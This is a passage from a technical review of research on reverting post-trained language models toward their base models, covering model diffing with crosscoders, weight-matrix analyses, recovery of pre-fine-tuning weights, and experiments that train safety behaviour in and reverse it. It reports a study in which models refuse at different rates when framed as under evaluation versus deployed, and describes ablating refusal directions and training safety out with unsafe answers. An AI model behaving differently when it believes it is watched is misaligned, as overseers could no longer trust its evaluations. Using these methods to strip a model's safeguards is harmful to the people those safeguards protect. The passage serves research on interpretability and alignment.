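Base and post-trained models can differ in when they refuse as well as how often. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B on 20 test items, each presented as an internal safety evaluation, as real deployment, or with neither context. The base model refused 10.7 percentage points less often in the evaluation setting than in the deployment setting. Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 points in the evaluation setting but only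 18.6 in deployment, which reversed the order. Fine-tuning that then lowered refusals equally in both settings would leave this reversed order in place and so fail to recover the base model's pattern. This is a pilot result from only 20 items, but it is an example of a difference that an overall refusal rate would hide.

The base model and the assistant may also refuse through different internal mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues found very little similarity between the two models' refusal directions. Removing the assistant's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the assistant left them at 95%. They found similarly limited transfer from base to assistant in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

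In the earlier experiment, which tested the reverse transfer in the same Qwen and Gemma models, the chat model's direction did control refusal in the base model. This suggested that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism. The two results can both be true if post-training built on that mechanism and changed it. The base model's refusal direction may also have been poorly estimated, because the model refuses only a fifth of harmful requests. If the mechanism did change, disabling the assistant's version would not restore the base model's.

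### What a diff recovers with the true base model

All this work started from a behaviour researchers already knew about, whereas a diff is supposed to find changes nobody has listed in advance. Even with the true base model, it does this imperfectly. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of these were false positives.

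The fault lies in the crosscoder's penalty, which multiplies each feature's firing strength by the combined length of its two directions. This can go wrong in two ways:

- If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, keeping a direction for it there may cost more in penalty than it saves in reconstruction error. Training then shrinks that direction to zero, and the concept looks new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.
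- The crosscoder can also describe a shared concept with one chat-only feature and other features for the base model, which they call latent decoupling. Suppose a shared feature fires with strength 1 and has two directions of length 1, for a penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature of the same strength and length cost 1 each, which is also 2, so the penalty does not favour the correct description.

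Their test for these errors, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits the base model's data, does the same for the chat model, and takes the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a high ratio means the base model has it too. The ratio is computed once on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and once on the crosscoder's reconstructions, to detect decoupling. To count as chat-specific, a feature had to score below 0.2 on the first and below 0.5 on the second, and most of the 3,176 features did not.

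A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the most active features and drops the penalty on their lengths. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test and were easy to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, one on stereotypes, one on questions about the model's own feelings, and one when the user states something false. Together, these features give a more detailed picture than a single refusal direction, and much of that detail has nothing to do with safety.

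About 40% of these features fire mainly on the special tokens of the chat format. This could be a serious problem when reverting an assistant by training it on plain text, which doesn't contain those tokens. The training might still change how the model processes them, since all tokens pass through the same weights, but it wouldn't directly push their activations back towards the base model's.

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the crosscoder captured. Like Dumas and colleagues, they ran corrected base activations through the chat model's later layers, using 512 conversations. The full set of corrections closed 59% of the KL gap over whole answers and 78% on the second to tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large on those tokens, so the concentration in early tokens that Qi and colleagues observed also appears in everyday conversations.

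The rest of the answer still matters. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. Even with the true base model as the baseline, the crosscoder left 41% of the gap open, though the difference autoencoder of Dumas and colleagues left far less. Results like these are the fair standard for a reverted model. If a crosscoder trained against a reverted model explains half of the chat model's behaviour, much of the shortfall would also have occurred with the true base model.

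### How deep the rest of post-training goes

Some parts of a model barely change in post-training. Du and colleagues located where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts by swapping activations between true and false statements and checking which swaps flipped the answer. The maps for the base model and the assistant correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. A classifier trained to recognise true statements from the base model's activations was also accurate on the assistant, to within 4 percentage points of one trained on the assistant itself. Reversion therefore has little to undo here, and its main risk is damaging representations that already nearly match.

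But they also found signs that the assistant had developed new representations while keeping the old ones. Activations that represent a fact in the base model almost always worked in the assistant, while those from the assistant often failed in the base model. If the new representations survive a reversion, they are leftovers from post-training, even though both models know the same facts.

The training method also affects how far the activations move. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six kinds of preference training to three small models. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern only a late stage of post-training. On a conversation test, Qwen3-4B scored 7.35 before this training and between 7.28 and 7.39 after five of the six methods. Internally, however, PPO and SimPO largely preserved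 the geometry of the activations, while DPO rotated features present both before and after training and made it harder for a linear classifier to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. An investigator with only the final weights may not know which method the developer used.

Training a model to reason at length is a bigger intervention than teaching it to refuse. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this change using abilities the base model already had. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on each reasoning model's activations to sort the model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they then learned a vector that pushes the base model to take that kind of step.

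In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the necessary kinds of reasoning steps and mainly lacked the ability to select when to use them.

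Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation, which is training on a stronger model's written reasoning. QwQ-32B was trained both ways. The accuracies below are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed, averaged over three sets of maths problems.

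| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
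| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distilled models, which matches the average when QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The three 32B models are the easiest to compare because they share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model's own abilities accounted for about two thirds of what reinforcement learning had added, but only a fifth of what distillation had added.

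The learned vectors contributed to the reinforcement-learning hybrids' gains, though they acted on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrids perform worse than the base model alone.

Still, it is easy to read too much into the 76% figure. On the two harder problem sets, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B models closed only 49 to 60% of the gap. The best results came from the smallest model, whose accuracy on those sets had risen only about 10 points with training. The measure is accuracy on maths problems, so a hybrid could score well while writing text quite different from the reasoning model's. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could partly reflect the difficulty of finding good vectors.

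If their interpretation is right, reverting a model trained with reinforcement learning would mostly mean changing when it uses steps that its base model could already perform. Reverting a distilled model would also mean undoing changes to the steps themselves, since it has learned or reworked some of them. Training it on plain text might stop it from reasoning aloud without undoing those changes, which would then be missing from the diff.

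## What comparisons of weights show

Several research groups have compared base models' weights with those of their post-trained versions and found that the change follows simple patterns. If the patterns were strict enough, an investigator could calculate the base model from the final snapshot instead of training a substitute. So far, though, an investigator needs both sets of weights to describe the change using these patterns.

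### Routes through a matrix

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits the matrix W into a sum of separate routes:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Route i takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along the direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. In matrix form, the sum of all the routes is W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions (the singular vectors) and Σ holds the singular values, from largest to smallest.

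Training can change a weight matrix's singular values or the input and output directions they apply to. Two matrices with the same singular values can do different things. For example, a matrix that triples a vector's first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1, and so does a matrix that triples the second and leaves the first unchanged.

### Two regularities

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and with reasoning versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Within each matrix, post-training had multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor. The factor was also nearly the same across layers and types of matrix, except that in the reasoning models the attention output matrix, which passes on the results of the attention heads,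 had grown by 36 to 41%.

| Base model | Instruction-tuned version | Reasoning version, most matrices | Reasoning version, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The second regularity concerns the directions. Post-training rotated the input and output directions of each matrix in almost the same way. With a scaling factor α and a rotation Q, the two regularities together give

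W(post-trained) ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

To test the scaling, He and Cao replaced a post-trained model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded factor. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, up from 85.1%. Using singular values from a Qwen model with the same shape but different pretraining reduced the score to zero. The scaled values aren't a perfect match, as accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 30.4% to 26.0%.

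Their restoration experiments test the rotation. They first reset the directions on one side of each attention matrix to the base model's and left the other side rotated. The model produced nonsense and scored zero on all four tests. They then worked out the rotation from the intact side and applied it to the reset side, which brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5%. General knowledge recovered less well, reaching 41.3% compared with 48.0% originally. The same repair was less reliable in the feed-forward matrices, where one version made the 14B reasoning model collapse.

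What these experiments restored was the post-trained model, and He and Cao needed the base model's directions to do it.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect matched rotations after any small change to a matrix, whatever caused it. Take two routes with singular values σ₁ > σ₂. Let p₁₂ be the connection that the change adds from the second input direction to the first output direction, and p₂₁ the connection it adds from the first input direction to the second output direction. To first order, the input directions turn by an angle a and the output directions by an angle b, where

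a + b = (p₁₂ + p₂₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

b − a = (p₂₁ − p₁₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

If the singular values are 1.01 and 1.00 and the added connections are 0.001 and 0.002, both sides turn by roughly 8 degrees, and their rotations differ by only about 0.03 degrees. A large weight matrix has thousands of singular values, many of them close together, so matched rotations like these must be common. This would also explain why He and Cao saw the strongest directions rotate least, since their singular values tend to be further apart. A small reversion update would produce matched rotations too, so their presence would not show that the reversion had retraced post-training.

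He and Cao suggest using the match as a fingerprint to tell whether one model descends from another. A reverted model would probably pass this test against its base model, but so would the snapshot it came from.

### What a second study adds

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 chains of post-training with 29 steps in all, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They express each weight change ΔW in the base model's own directions, as P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀, and divide it into three parts:

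- The diagonal of P makes existing routes stronger or weaker.
- The rest of P connects existing input directions to different output directions.
- Whatever P cannot express reads or writes along directions that the base matrix did not use. This part exists only in matrices that are not square.

Qi, Tang and Zhu also found that the singular values kept their proportions. The lists of a matrix's singular values before and after post-training had an average cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every step. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so this result is compatible with the scaling factors He and Cao report. Both studies examined the 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. He and Cao's factors for that model's seven types of matrix imply that the largest change in a singular value should average about 7.8% of the largest singular value, and Qi, Tang and Zhu measured 7.9%.

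They then rebuilt the post-trained models without the diagonal part. In 24 of the 25 steps that had improved maths scores by at least a point, the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of these steps the diagonal made up about 1% of the squared change or less, and removing a random part of the same size also did little harm. A Qwen3-8B fine-tune in which the diagonal made up 15% is more informative. Removing the diagonal lowered its score by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 points for a random part of the same size.

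The exception was the distilled 1.5B model, which fell from 49.2% to 28.9% and got stuck in loops of second-guessing, writing "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46. He and Cao had replaced the same model's singular values without this damage, but they kept the enlarged attention output matrix. Removing the diagonal cancels much of that enlargement, which probably explains the difference.

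In both studies, therefore, most of what post-training adds is in the directions, which an investigator can't work out without the base model. Even if He and Cao's formula held exactly, the snapshot would give only the products UQ and VQ, and every possible rotation Q would give a different candidate for the base model. For a large square matrix, a rotation has about half as many free numbers as the matrix itself, so the formula would only halve the number of unknowns. The scaling factor isn't fixed either, as the table above shows. Someone who knew that a model had learned from long written reasoning might guess that its attention output matrix had grown by about 1.4 and shrink it again, but this wouldn't restore its original directions. The division in *GRRR* doesn't help, because calculating P requires the base model's U₀ and V₀.

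### Exact recovery from several fine-tunes

Under one condition, exact recovery is possible. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start with several models that different people made from the same parent using LoRA. Each one's weight matrix is W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where W is the shared parent matrix and Mᵢ is a low-rank correction. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, finds W in three steps:

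1. It takes the average of all the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess at W.
2. It subtracts the guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keeps only the strongest routes of the difference, as many as the LoRA rank allows. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
3. It subtracts each estimate from its fine-tuned matrix, averages the results to get a better guess at W, and returns to the second step.

The method needs no training data and doesn't require running the models. With 12 instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the recovered weights were typically about 8,000 times closer to the parent's than any one version's were. With eight versions trained on preferences, they were about a million times closer. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, five fine-tunes were enough to recover the parent's weights. Unlike fine-tuning a snapshot to behave like a base model, this method also lets the investigator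 check whether it worked, by measuring how well W and the corrections reproduce the fine-tuned matrices. The error in that reproduction had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error.

Spectral DeTuning can't recover a base model from a single post-trained model. With only one weight matrix, any low-rank correction fits perfectly, including no correction at all, so there is no way to tell which is right. Fine-tunes that other people have made from a released assistant don't help, because the method would recover their common parent, which is the assistant itself. The developer would have to release several assistants, each trained separately from the same base model using LoRA. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models made that way, and they call recovery after full fine-tuning "probably the hardest case".

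### New directions left by LoRA

LoRA also matters when the investigator uses it for the reversion. Shuttleworth and colleagues call the strong new directions they found in LoRA fine-tunes "intruder dimensions". To count them, they compare the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. A vector is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original vector is below a chosen threshold. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA versions of LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to 256, but training on maths data at rank 2,048 with the recommended scaling produced none.

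Intruders appear to damage what the model learned in pretraining. In RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with a broader measure of forgetting was 0.59. Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested whether intruders cause the forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on maths, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size, which reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

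Training the snapshot on plain text with LoRA is meant to bring back the behaviour of pretraining, but LoRA tends to add strong directions that were in neither the base model nor the snapshot. A method that subtracts activations could easily show these artefacts as large effects of post-training. The reversion may damage pretrained behaviour less than the fine-tuning in these experiments did, because its text resembles the pretraining data.

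Intruders may be more of a problem when training starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn with LoRA, each task added its own intruders, and the model lost earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning. *VeFA* (2025) reports more intruders on three language tasks than on three others, and suggests the reason is that training on the first three started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on another task. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

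In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derive the strength at which a LoRA update to a given layer starts to create intruders. In tests on 18 LoRA fine-tunes across seven kinds of model, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82% of layers. The predicted threshold also indicated where performance on ordinary text began to decline. Full fine-tuning spreads its change so widely that it stays far below the threshold in every layer. Since the calculation uses the weights of the model being fine-tuned, someone reverting a snapshot could use it to avoid intruders without having the base model. But avoiding intruders removes only one kind of artefact, and does not move the weights back towards the base model's.

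### What a small weight change is worth

If a reversion barely changes the weights, the reverted model is close to the post-trained snapshot, but not necessarily to the original base model. If post-training moved the weights by a distance d and the reversion moved them by s, the reverted model is at least d − s from the base.

Qi, Tang and Zhu measured these distances relative to the overall size of the starting weights. Supervised fine-tuning moved Olmo 3 7B by 25%, and the later stages moved it by another 0.2%. A reversion that moved the final model by 1% would leave it more than 23% away from its base. Supervised fine-tuning moved one Qwen2.5-Math-7B model by only 0.6%, so a small reversion of that model would end up near the base because the model was already close to it.

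The direction of the weight change matters as much as its size. If c is the cosine similarity between the reversion's change and the direction back to the base, even a change of the ideal length leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the original distance. Halving the distance requires a cosine of 0.87. In the chains that Qi, Tang and Zhu studied, later stages of training were almost perpendicular to earlier ones. Six of the 12 reversed the earlier change slightly, with cosines smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. Those stages weren't designed to restore the base, so training on plain text may move the weights more directly towards it.

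One of Qi, Tang and Zhu's results seems to show that two separate training runs can change a model's weights in almost the same direction. They compared two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on worked answers and the other by reinforcement learning, and the changes in weights had a cosine of 0.98. They attribute this to matched data and computing power, but a wrong baseline could also produce it. Their common starting point is Qwen3-14B, which is the name of Alibaba's post-trained release. If both versions actually descend from Qwen3-14B-Base, both measured changes contain the same difference between the two releases, which would make the changes look alike.

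LoRA's low rank limits the recovery further. The stable rank of a weight change, which is its squared size divided by the square of its largest singular value, affects how much of it a rank-16 update could undo. For Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, the average stable rank was 200. In a matrix with that stable rank, the 16 strongest directions hold at most 8% of the squared change, so even the best possible rank-16 update would leave about 96% of the distance to the original weights. The attempt to revert gpt-oss-20b also used a low-rank update, so it may face the same limit. For the lightly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, the average stable rank was only 11, so this argument doesn't rule out an almost complete recovery.

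Even a model whose weights are close to the base model's can behave differently. Reinforcement learning changed the weights of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B by only 0.2% but raised its average score on five maths tests from 9.6% to 49.7%.

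## Experiments that train a change in and then reverse it

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how close a reverted gpt-oss model comes to its base model. Researchers can still study what reversal restores by taking a model they have, training a change into it, reversing the change and comparing the result with the original. Across these experiments, the original behaviour can come back quickly, but it is less certain whether the rest of the model comes back with it.

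### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that reversion takes little training. It argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return a post-trained model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. Its formal definition comes close to describing a good reverted model. A model is elastic with respect to some training if a simple procedure, using a much smaller dataset, can bring the trained model back to within a fixed distance of the original.

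Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. The usual training loss measures the same quantity, so a model that predicts its training text better also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues then consider a model that compresses three datasets at once: a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and an even smaller set D₃ that represents later fine-tuning. Each counts in proportion to its size. They derive that as D₃ grows, the compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as that of the pretraining data, where

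k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, the fine-tuning should affect what the model learned from the alignment set about a million times more than what it learned from the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

However, the derivation is a weak guide to real fine-tuning. It assumes the model learns all three datasets together, but in practice the pretraining data are no longer used once fine-tuning starts. It also assumes the datasets are independent, so it doesn't cover the obvious way to reverse safety tuning, which is to train on unsafe answers to the same kinds of question.

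The theorem also has a problem with its signs. Ji and colleagues measure compression by log M − γ, where γ is the compressed length divided by the original length and M is fixed for each dataset. Better compression means a smaller γ and so a larger log M − γ, but they treat smaller values of the measure as better. In the theorem, the measure rises for both datasets as D₃ grows, which by their own definition means that the fine-tuning slightly improves the compression of both. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the smaller dataset to be more sensitive, but it does not prove that fine-tuning sends a model back towards pretraining, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

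These experiments test two consequences of elasticity. One, which Ji and colleagues call resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so undoing some training should be easier than doing it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts and trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instructions, training the last checkpoint on the first one's answers gave a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.235 for training the first on the last one's answers.

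The result is consistent, but the difference ranges from 0.1% to 42%. The two directions also use different target texts, so a lower loss may only mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

The other consequence, rebound, is more relevant to reversion. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of answers to risky questions. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fall as the model returning to its pretraining distribution, and the levelling off as resistance to leaving it again.

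The effect was stronger in larger models (comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model). It also appeared in a model with 72 billion parameters, when the reversal used DPO, and when training on negative reviews came before training on positive ones. If the trend continues, current models should be especially easy to revert, because they are large and pretrained on trillions of tokens.

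But rebound does not show that the models returned to their starting point, because Ji and colleagues scored the sentiment or safety of the answers, not each model's distance from the original. One would also expect training on opposite examples to make the score fall quickly and then level off, since a model cannot write fewer than zero positive reviews. Larger models also generally learn new tasks from fewer examples, which could explain the effect of size.

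The models with the most positive training ended up with lower scores than the others, which counts against a simple return. If all the models had returned to the same base, they would have had the same score, so some must have stopped short of it or gone past it.

The changes were also small compared with real post-training, using at most 10,000 examples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity over a model's full pretraining and alignment.

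### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for rebound. They work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives a safe answer. The simplest version covers answers of a single token and assumes that training on one token has no special effect on similar ones. Let s be the probability of a safe answer, q⁺ the model's distribution over its safe answers, q⁻ its distribution over its unsafe answers, p the distribution of answers in the training data, and η the learning rate. Then

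Δs ≈ η s(1 − s) [ (q⁺ − q⁻)·p − s‖q⁺‖² + (1 − s)‖q⁻‖² ]

The term (q⁺ − q⁻)·p is the driving force, which comes from the training data. It is positive when those data resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which comes from the model. The quantity ‖q⁺‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities of the safe answers, and it is large when the model nearly always gives the same safe answer.

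For example, suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are so varied that ‖q⁻‖² is close to zero. If its safe answers are all the same refusal, ‖q⁺‖² is 1 and the rebound force is about −0.9. If they are spread evenly over ten refusals, ‖q⁺‖² is 0.1 and the force is only about −0.09. A model that has learned a single refusal should therefore lose it much more easily than a model that has learned ten.

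The formula has no term for the base model. If the training data exactly match what the model already does, the two forces cancel and s stays the same. The rebound force can explain why a strongly trained behaviour is easy to weaken, but not why the rest of the model would return to its state after pretraining. The full version of the theory covers answers of any length and accounts for how training on one token affects the predictions of others, but it has no term for the base model either.

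Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about stock refusals on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained the models on the same harmful requests with four sets of safe answers: one fixed refusal, ten refusal templates, ordinary safe answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then reversed the training, using either unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca instructions. At the same level of safety, the models trained on less varied answers lost that safety faster with both kinds of data.

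The Alpaca result is more useful for reversion because those instructions don't directly oppose safety tuning. A reversion on harmless text might likewise remove stock refusals quickly but leave more varied habits in place. The comparison is partly confounded, because the less varied datasets also produced lower safety scores to begin with. Huang and colleagues say only that their experiments are consistent with the theory, because they cannot measure the two forces directly in a model of this size.

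### What remains when the behaviour returns

Their main experiment has three stages. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B and gave each a short round of instruction tuning so that it could answer questions. For safety, the stages were as follows, with up to 8,192 examples in each:

1. Train the change in, using safe answers to BeaverTails questions.
2. Reverse it, using unsafe answers from the same collection.
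3. Re-expose the model to the safe answers and measure how fast it relearns them.

Huang and colleagues repeated this with positive and negative film reviews, and with harmful advice that makes a model misbehave more broadly. They included Qwen in these tests but not in the safety test, because they thought its released base version already included safety training.

Behaviour returned to its starting level after a short period of reversal training, however long the first stage had lasted. Harmful advice was just as easy to reverse, so bad behaviour can be trained out of a model as readily as good behaviour.

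Huang and colleagues then looked for differences that the behaviour scores would not show. They evaluated every training step near the point where a model's score returned to its starting level, and chose the checkpoint that matched that level best. For safety and sentiment, the match had to be within half a percentage point. On Gemma-2-2B, they measured the probability that these matched models assigned to the first-stage data. The table gives the average log-probability per token in the first of three runs. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

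| First-stage data | Base model | 128 steps, then reversal | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Positive reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Negative reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |
| Harmful advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a reversal that brought the safety score back to its starting level, the model's log-probability for the safe answers was still 0.335 higher than the base model's. With natural logarithms, this makes each token about 1.4 times as likely on average, and a 20-token answer about 800 times as likely. An investigator who used this model as a baseline for logit subtraction would underestimate the effect of the safety training on these answers, even though the model and the base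 model would score the same on a safety test.

Some of this difference may not be left over from the first stage. Huang and colleagues describe the reference model only as the base model and do not mention training it on the reversal data. The other models had been trained on thousands of unsafe answers to the same kinds of question, which could have made any answer to such questions more probable. If the reference model predates the instruction tuning, that tuning may also have contributed. A better reference would be a model that had gone through everything except the first stage.

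The film reviews suggest that this matters. After 128 steps, about 85% of the total rise for positive reviews had already appeared, compared with about two thirds for the safe answers. The reversal used negative reviews, which share most of their vocabulary and form with positive ones, so it probably made all film reviews more likely.

The continued rise after that is better evidence of a leftover. As the first stage lengthened from 128 to 1,024 steps, the log-probability of the safe answers rose by another 0.111, or about 12% per token. All three runs showed a steady rise for the safe answers and for both kinds of review, though the results for harmful advice were noisier. Exposure to the reversal data can't explain why longer first stages left higher values, because all these models saw that data. But some of the rise could come from a longer reversal, since models with more safety training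 may have needed more steps to return to their starting score. The paper doesn't report how many reversal steps each model took.

The results also don't show how much of the first-stage training the reversal removed. Calculating that share requires the log-probability at the end of the first stage, which the paper does not report. Without it, the difference of 0.335 could be a small part of what the safety training added or most of it.

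### Faster relearning

A model can keep such differences without any change in its safety score, because the score only measures the total probability of safe answers. Suppose a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests and divides its refusals equally among ten phrases. Safety training raises the refusal rate and makes one phrase dominant, and the reversal then brings the rate back to 20%. If the dominant phrase still makes up 90% of refusals, the model uses it on 18% of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the base model.

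The same example shows why such a model might relearn its safety training faster. If the new training data contain only the dominant phrase, the driving force in the simple formula is 0.9 for the reversed model and 0.1 for the base model. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. In the third stage of their experiment, models with a longer first stage relearned faster, even though all started from matched scores. This happened with safety, harmful advice and both kinds of film review, and they report the same pattern in the other models they tested.

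Relearning speed could help detect a leftover that an ordinary behaviour test misses, but it would be hard to use on a released assistant. The investigator would have to know which behaviour to retrain, and would need a model without the leftover to measure normal learning speed. If the suspected behaviour is hidden, the investigator would probably have neither.

Huang and colleagues limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and most of it does not yet cover DPO or other preference training. The theory assumes that the way training on one text affects predictions on another stays fairly stable, and they consider it unclear whether this holds at industrial scale. The log-probability results come from a single small model, so it's also unknown whether the leftovers shrink or grow in larger ones.

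### How far the two accounts conflict

Both groups found that fine-tuning can reverse a behaviour quickly, but they disagree about how it affects the rest of the model. According to the elasticity account, the model tends to return toward its pretraining distribution, so a good reversal should restore much more than the tested behaviour. According to Huang and colleagues, traces of the model's training history remain after the behaviour has returned.

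The measurements don't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues measured behaviour, and their definition of elasticity allows some remaining distance from the original. Huang and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a pull towards pretraining, but point out that this alone would not explain why longer training leaves a larger trace. The results do conflict with the stronger claim that a model has returned to its base once it behaves like the base again.

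*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test by fine-tuning two assistants on 3,000 harmless instructions, then measuring each model's distance from both its base and its post-trained version. The experiment compared randomly chosen examples, examples that produced the largest gradients, and examples that produced medium-sized gradients. Large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where an assistant would normally write more.

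| Model | Examples | KL from base model | KL from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

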